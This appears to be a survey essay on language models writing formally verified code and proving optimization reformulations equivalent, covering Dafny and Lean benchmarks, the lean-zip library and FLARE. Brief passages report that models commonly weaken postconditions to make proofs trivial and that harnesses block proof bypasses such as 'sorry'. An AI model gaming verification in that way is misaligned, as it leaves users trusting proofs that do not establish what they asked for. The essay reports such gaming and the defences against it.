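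Strengthening the specification until it passes the test would make an incidental detail of one program a requirement. If the specification demands the first position, a later version that returns the second counts as incorrect, even though the change harms no user. It is better to replace y = f(x) in the test with a looser relation, such as "both positions hold the same value", and prove that every output the specification allows has that relation to the program's output.

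### How often models succeed

*SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a program that verifies and one that does what was intended. In its system, GPT-5.5 writes a specification from a task given in English, then writes Dafny code for it, and Dafny checks the result. If the check fails, the system classifies the error and runs a matching repair step, such as adding a loop invariant, for up to five rounds.

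Dafny verified a program for 91.6% of 178 tasks, and for 86.5% the program was also provably equivalent to a reference. The equivalence check compares preconditions, postconditions and outputs. About nine programs therefore verified against the model's own specification but did not match the reference. The ten other methods compared had similar gaps, from 5.7 to 8.4 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues forbid the model to change the specification while it writes the code, because models commonly weaken the postcondition to make the proof trivial. One repair step may still add preconditions, such as requiring an input to be non-negative. These preconditions are often what the user meant, but the proof then covers fewer inputs.

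Models do very well when people supply the specification. Yao (2026) tested this task, known as vericoding, in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. The model receives a formal specification in Lean and has to write both the program and the proof. The harness rejects answers that contain `sorry`, new axioms or other known ways of bypassing the proof.

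Yao ran GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications. With five attempts, no reasoning and no way to search Mathlib, it solved 24.6% of them. With reasoning, a search tool and a continuing conversation, it solved 60.3% within 10 model calls and 95.0% within 50. On the hardest group, which involved arithmetic on very large numbers, its success rate rose from 32% after 20 calls to 87% after 50. Yao also tried having a second agent direct the search and switch between approaches, but the best version solved only 88.2%, apparently because switching interrupted the long runs that the hardest proofs need. OpenAI already had a newer model when Yao tested GPT-5.4.

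Proofs about code took much more work in earlier projects. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took roughly 20 person-years. The ImperialViolet post describes a simple decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean, and states four properties of a table the decompressor builds, such as that the table has the right size and that every entry leads to a valid one. Several language models could prove all four in about 20 minutes, using a small part of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier.

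### When the reference specification is wrong

Another way to test a model's specification is to compare it with one that experts wrote. *CLEVER* (2025), a Lean benchmark, does this for 161 short programming problems. The model reads the problem in English, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes the program and proves it correct. In the original tests, the best systems completed every step for one problem.

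*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), an expanded version of *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that much of the difficulty came from the references. Of the 161 expert specifications, 80 were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

In 48 of the 80, the expert had made a slip in Lean. The most common was to write "P and Q" for "if P then Q". Suppose a function should halve even numbers, and it doesn't matter what it does with odd ones. Written with "and", the specification requires every number to be even, so no program can meet it. The same slip in a specification for doubling makes that one impossible too, and then Lean can prove that halving and doubling are equivalent:

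```lean
example (f : ℕ → ℕ) :
    (∀ n : ℕ, Even n ∧ f n = n / 2) ↔ (∀ n : ℕ, Even n ∧ f n = 2 * n) :=
  ⟨fun h => absurd (h 1).1 (by decide), fun h => absurd (h 1).1 (by decide)⟩
```

Both directions start from the false assumption that 1 is even. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has this form, and Claude proved two such empty equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest either comparing the specifications separately at each input, which would expose the difference at n = 2, or requiring a program that meets each specification.

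A good specification can also fail to match a sound reference. For 13 problems, the English description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the expert's. Most of the disagreements were about unusual inputs, such as whether the function has to handle them at all. Asking Claude to write out every reasonable reading hardly helped. It produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 matched.

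The table shows how much the scoring method matters. A specification counts as valid here if the agent that compared it with the reference judged it a reasonable reading of the English. It counts as accepted if it was provably equivalent to the reference.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid specifications, of 161 | 159 | 150 | 140 |
| Accepted specifications, of 161 | 67 | 60 | 46 |
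| Programs proved correct, of the 78 problems with usable references | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Valid specification and a program proved to meet it, of 157 feasible problems | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

The validity figures are less reliable than the others because they rest on the agents' own judgment. Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work, and Claude also had an extra round of attempts at specifications. Four of the 161 problems were infeasible for any agent, two of them because a solution depended on an open conjecture, such as Collatz.

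Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct despite the flaw, especially when it made the specification weaker. A successful proof is therefore poor evidence that the specification is right. Comparing two independently written specifications revealed far more of the errors.

### The compression library lean-zip

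In early 2026, Claude produced a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in countless programs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 Claude sessions over two months, under Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. The result, lean-zip, comes with a theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

`decompress (compress data level) = .ok data`

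The names here are simplified. The theorem holds for every compression level and for any data smaller than 1 GiB. Leonardo de Moura explains in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the size limit was a by-product of how Claude built the proof. By June, the version Lean presented let the caller set the limit.

This is a strong result about real software, but the statement alone is a weak specification. Two functions that do nothing also satisfy it:

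```lean
def fakeCompress (data : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := data
def fakeDecompress (data : List UInt8) : Option (List UInt8) := some data

example (data : List UInt8) :
    fakeDecompress (fakeCompress data) = some data := rfl
```

The theorem does not require the output to be smaller than the input, or to be in a format that other programs can read. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is that it passed zlib's existing tests.

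In April, Kiran Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had Claude attack it with fuzzers, tools that run a program on vast numbers of altered inputs. In over 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs cover.

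One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, and is separate from the runtime bug that the developers fixed in August. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using 64-bit arithmetic. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. The program could then read far more data into this 23-byte buffer than it could hold, which could overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a ZIP archive with a false size could trigger it. A proof that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the archive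 contains would have ruled out the crash and blocked this route to the runtime bug.

Gopinathan compares the result to earlier tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler. Those tests found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. In both cases, testing found no bugs in the code that had been proved correct.

### Is verified code overrated?

In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic argued that a proof of safety depends on a model of the world that may be incomplete and on assumptions that nobody has verified. A bug in Lean's runtime is a small example of an unverified assumption, because every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

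De Moura's post contains another example, although he uses it to argue for verification. A cryptographic library can return all the right answers but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key. A proof about its outputs would miss this. De Moura replies that the specification should also require the running time not to depend on the key, and that tests and human reviewers would probably miss the problem too. His reply is a good one once somebody has thought of timing, but it doesn't address Hatfield-Dodds's worry about problems that nobody has anticipated.

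The main reply is that a short specification is easier to review than long code. The specification for sorting a list of numbers has two conditions, however complicated the algorithm is. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents that verified xv6, a small operating system, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Most of those lines are proofs, which nobody has to read as long as Rocq accepts them and they establish the intended main theorem. Most of the project's internal specifications also need little trust, because mistakes in them would normally make the main proof fail. For code that is hard to specify with a short list of conditions, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving a fast one equivalent to it.

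In CLEVER, experts got half of the short specifications wrong, even though a beginner could have written the programs. But the specifications were short enough that it was practical to audit all 161 and explain each mistake. The argument that specifications are easier to check than code is therefore convincing for sorting, compression and similar tasks, if someone also tries to satisfy the specification with a useless program or compares the specification with a second version. The argument is much weaker for software such as tax software, where the rules may be as long as the code that applies them.

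Generating specifications automatically is not enough either. Lim and colleagues discuss a system that takes the small test programs that projects already maintain for fuzzing and turns each one into a theorem that the program never crashes. Developers don't have to write anything, but a function can satisfy such a theorem and still return the wrong output, as `emptySort` does. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it, and they propose theorems that cover any sequence of calls to a library instead of one fixed sequence.

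If the remaining risk lies in the specification, the agent that writes the proof should not be free to change the specification. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project that enforces this rule while verifying another compression library. Each proving agent may edit only one proof file. If an agent finds a goal unprovable, it must explain why and propose one specific correction, and a person decides whether to change the specification.

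## Proving that two optimization models are the same problem

An optimization model is already a kind of specification. It describes which answers are allowed and which is best, and a solver then searches for the best one. The most common form in industry is the mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. Its variables are the decisions to make, and some must be whole numbers. Its constraints are linear equations and inequalities that the variables must satisfy, and its objective is a linear quantity to minimize or maximize. Any choice of values that satisfies the constraints is a feasible point.

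*OptiMind* (2025) describes language models that turn plain-language descriptions into mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) a solver can run. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses them to rewrite MILPs so that they solve faster, since two equivalent versions can differ in solving time by orders of magnitude. The rewritten version is useful only if it still represents the same problem.

### Why the optimal value is a poor test

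The usual check is to solve both versions on some data and compare the optimal values, but unrelated problems can have the same optimal value. For example, the minimum of x₁ + x₂, where each variable is 0 or 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, is 1, which is also the fewest 50-seat buses that can carry 40 people.

*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives a less obvious example. A workshop earns $50 on each desk and $30 on each bookshelf. Each item takes one machine hour, 100 hours are available, and at most 70 bookshelves will sell. The best plan is to make 100 desks, for $5,000. Deleting the limit on bookshelves changes neither the plan nor the profit, so the comparison does not detect the error. But if a bookshelf earned $60, the best plan under the shortened model would be to make 100 bookshelves, 30 of which would not sell.

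Comparing optimal values also rejects good rewrites. If one version measures costs in dollars and the other in cents, the optimal values differ by a factor of 100 even though the best plan is the same.

### A substitution that preserves the problem

Take the two-variable problem again and substitute yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ. The constraint becomes y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the objective becomes 2 − y₁ − y₂. Dropping the constant leaves the problem of minimizing −y₁ − y₂. Its optimum is −1 instead of 1, but the feasible points match up exactly:

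| (x₁, x₂) | Old objective | (y₁, y₂) | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The new objective is always the old one minus 2, so optimal solutions remain optimal. Setting xᵢ = 1 − yᵢ converts a solution of the new problem into a solution of the old one.

### EquivaMap

*EquivaMap* (2025), by Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, tests for a mapping of this kind. A language model proposes formulas that turn a solution of the new problem into a solution of the original. A solver then solves the new problem, and software checks whether the translated solution is feasible and optimal in the original.

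The test is based on a definition called quasi-Karp equivalence, named after the reductions that complexity theorists use to compare problems. It applies to two problems with all their numbers filled in. It requires a map f that sends every optimal solution of the new problem to an optimal solution of the original. Both finding and applying f must take polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size). Without some time limit, f could ignore the new problem and solve the original from scratch.

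The accompanying dataset, EquivaFormulation, pairs small optimization problems with versions altered in standard ways. Some alterations preserve the problem, such as renaming variables, rescaling the objective or adding slack variables, which measure how much of a limit is unused. Others do not, such as swapping in an unrelated problem or deleting constraints that do not affect the optimum. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal ran the released code on 2,178 of these pairs to compare it with their own system. The released code classified 88.8% correctly, and their system 99.8%. The released code did worst on rescaled objectives, with 166 of 243 right, and got 197 of 243 right when constraints had been deleted.

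When a constraint is deleted, the dataset's label can conflict with the definition. At the original prices, the workshop's two models have the same optimal plan, so they are quasi-Karp equivalent, but the dataset labels such pairs non-equivalent. That label makes sense only if the model will be used again with other prices.

Testing only one solution can also miss a bad map. In the substitution example, suppose the language model outputs the map x₁ = 1 − y₁ and x₂ = 0. If the solver returns y = (0, 1), the map gives x = (1, 0), which is optimal, so it passes the test. But the equally good solution y = (1, 0) gives x = (0, 0), which violates the constraint.

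### FLARE's definition

Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, set out to prove the claim for all data at once. They separate a formulation, such as a model of the travelling salesman problem for any set of cities, from an instance, which is the model for one particular set. Their constructive definition of reformulation asks for four maps:

- a data map, which turns the data for the original into data for the new formulation
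- a forward map, from feasible points of the original to feasible points of the new formulation
- a backward map in the other direction, computable in polynomial time
- an objective map, which is strictly increasing and converts old objective values into new ones.

Here is a simplified Lean version for a single instance with whole-number objectives, followed by the substitution example:

```lean
structure Reformulation {A B : Type} (okA : A → Prop) (okB : B → Prop)
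    (costA : A → ℤ) (costB : B → ℤ) where
  fwd : A → B
  bwd : B → A
  obj : ℤ → ℤ
  fwd_ok : ∀ a, okA a → okB (fwd a)
  bwd_ok : ∀ b, okB b → okA (bwd b)
  obj_mono : StrictMono obj
  fwd_cost : ∀ a, okA a → costB (fwd a) = obj (costA a)
  bwd_cost : ∀ b, okB b → costB b = obj (costA (bwd b))

def okX (x : ℤ × ℤ) : Prop :=
  (x.1 = 0 ∨ x.1 = 1) ∧ (x.2 = 0 ∨ x.2 = 1) ∧ 1 ≤ x.1 + x.2

def okY (y : ℤ × ℤ) : Prop :=
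  (y.1 = 0 ∨ y.1 = 1) ∧ (y.2 = 0 ∨ y.2 = 1) ∧ y.1 + y.2 ≤ 1

def substitution :
    Reformulation okX okY (fun x => x.1 + x.2) (fun y => -y.1 - y.2) where
  fwd x := (1 - x.1, 1 - x.2)
  bwd y := (1 - y.1, 1 - y.2)
  obj c := c - 2
  fwd_ok x h := by simp only [okX, okY] at *; omega
  bwd_ok y h := by simp only [okX, okY] at *; omega
  obj_mono := fun a b h => by show a - 2 < b - 2; omega
  fwd_cost x _ := by show -(1 - x.1) - (1 - x.2) = x.1 + x.2 - 2; omega
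  bwd_cost y _ := by show -y.1 - y.2 = (1 - y.1) + (1 - y.2) - 2; omega
```

`okX` and `okY` describe the feasible points. The first three fields of `substitution` are the maps, and the other five are proofs about them. Like a type equivalence, `substitution` contains functions that someone can run.

These conditions guarantee that an optimal solution to the new problem translates into an optimal solution to the original. Suppose y is optimal in the new problem and translates to x. If another feasible point of the original had a lower objective value than x, the forward map would send it to a feasible point of the new problem. Because the objective map is increasing, that point would have a lower objective value than y, contradicting the optimality of y. Robbins and colleagues chose this form because a prover only has to check feasibility and compare objective values, without proving that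 any solution is optimal.

### The agent and the checks

FLARE starts with a description of each formulation in mathematical notation, a Python program for each, and the data map, which the user fixes in advance. An agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 in the main experiment, works in an isolated container with access to Lean. It translates both formulations into Lean and judges whether the second is a reformulation of the first. If it decides that it is, it tries to write the maps and proofs.

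When the agent stops, separate software confirms that the files compile, that they contain a reformulation of the right type, and that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. By then, Lean's kernel has checked that the maps satisfy every condition for all data of the declared kind. FLARE rejects any claim that lacks such a certificate.

### Results

Robbins and colleagues built a harder benchmark, FormulationBench, and tested 54 pairs from it. All come from NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. If the problems were easy, the backward map could simply solve the original. The table shows how many pairs each method judged correctly.

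| Change | Valid? | Pairs | Comparing optimal values | EquivaMap | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables written with a fixed number of digits | no | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Added constraint that removes feasible solutions | no | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rescaled objective | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Different formulation with the same objective | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Solutions related by a nonlinear map | yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
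| All other pairs | mixed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first row shows the difference between testing an instance and proving a general claim. Writing a variable as two decimal digits works until the data require a value of 100. EquivaFormulation labelled this change valid, but Robbins and colleagues reversed the label. EquivaMap did slightly worse overall than comparing optimal values, because it can find only linear maps and so missed all five pairs in the fifth row.

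FLARE got all 54 pairs right, but the 42 certificates it produced for valid pairs are better evidence of its ability than its results on the 12 invalid ones. It was right on the invalid pairs because it produced no proof, and a system that never proved anything would get those right too. The effort varied with the problem. Across all 54 pairs, a run averaged about seven minutes and $1.18, and the most expensive cost $8.02. FLARE missed one valid pair with GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the latter mostly because time ran out. It didn't certify an invalid pair with either model.

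Opus 5 also judged all 54 pairs correctly without Lean when its prompt included the same definition and all the assumptions. That took 14 seconds and cost about five cents. Using Lean therefore didn't improve accuracy on this benchmark, but it did provide a proof that other people can check, which matters more on problems where nobody already knows the right answer.

Some published rewrites were wrong. In one case, two models were supposed to represent the same disaster relief problem. Suppose one hub can supply a region for free but takes two days, another costs 1 and takes no time, and the average delivery time may not exceed one day. The first model requires a single hub to serve each region, so the minimum cost is 1. The second lets each hub supply half of the region's demand, which lowers the minimum cost to 1/2.

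FLARE also failed to certify 5 of 43 constraints that a language-model system called EvoCut had proposed to speed up solvers. Manual proofs confirmed that all five remove feasible solutions. EvoCut had checked only that its constraints left the optimal value unchanged on a few test instances, and did not guarantee more.

FLARE cannot prove a rewrite invalid. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal use an SMT solver that can return a counterexample. After a language model proposes how the variables correspond, the solver searches for a point that is feasible in only one version, or for two feasible points that the versions rank differently. This check takes 0.03 seconds on average for MILPs, but it covers only models of a fixed size.

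### What the certificate depends on

A certificate links the new formulation to a reference, so any mistake in the reference carries over. Small assumptions in the reference can also determine whether a constraint is valid. Three of the invalid EvoCut constraints concern the travelling salesman problem, and they fail only with two or three cities. The reference allows as few as two cities, but if it had required at least four, these constraints would have been valid.

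In other cases, whether two models count as equivalent depends on the definition. FLARE requires a single objective map for all data. Dropping the constant in the substitution example requires subtracting 2, but with three variables it would require subtracting 3. A version of that rewrite for any number of variables therefore fails the definition, even though the solutions still match exactly. It meets the definition if the constant stays in the objective.

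FLARE's definition also compares feasible points that no planner would choose. In a pair of models for distributing food aid, one includes the cost of buying more food than the camps need and the other does not. The best plans never include surplus food, so solving one model solves the other, but the pair does not meet the definition.

*Verified reductions for optimization* (Bentkamp, Fernández Mir and Avigad, 2023), an earlier Lean project, uses a looser condition, requiring only that translating a feasible point in either direction never raises its objective value. This appears to allow the food models, since the translation can discard the surplus. But it forces the two optimal values to be equal, so it rules out a change from dollars to cents, which FLARE accepts.

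*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) uses several definitions of equivalence instead of one. For each pair of models, it reports separately whether the feasible points, their ranking, the optimal values and the optimal solutions agree, and gives evidence that can be rechecked with exact arithmetic. Of 334 usable models that GPT-5.4 wrote, at least 49 provably differed from the reference in one of these ways. The results apply to single instances.

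The Lean version of FLARE's definition leaves out the time limit on the backward map. For example, someone could replace a routing problem with the problem of picking the smallest number from a list of all possible route lengths. The backward map would then have to find a route of a given length, which is as hard as the original problem. FLARE permits Lean's axiom of choice, which can supply such a map without any way to compute it. Robbins and colleagues report that every backward map in their experiments was fast, but a user has to check the speed separately.

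The translation into Lean is the remaining risk, because the agent that writes the proof also writes both formal models. The final software checks do not compare those models, or the data map, with the originals. If the agent gave both models contradictory constraints, the proof would be trivial. Robbins and colleagues had a language model review every translation from the main experiment and had people review some of them. Neither review found errors. The inputs were already in precise notation, not English. Robbins and colleagues suggest replacing the agent's translation with a fixed program that converts a standard modelling language into Lean.

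The benchmark's formulations all come from academic collections. According to *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (2026), industrial models have thousands to hundreds of thousands of variables and constraints, grouped into families. A Lean translation can state each family once, so its length depends on the number of families, not on the size of the data.
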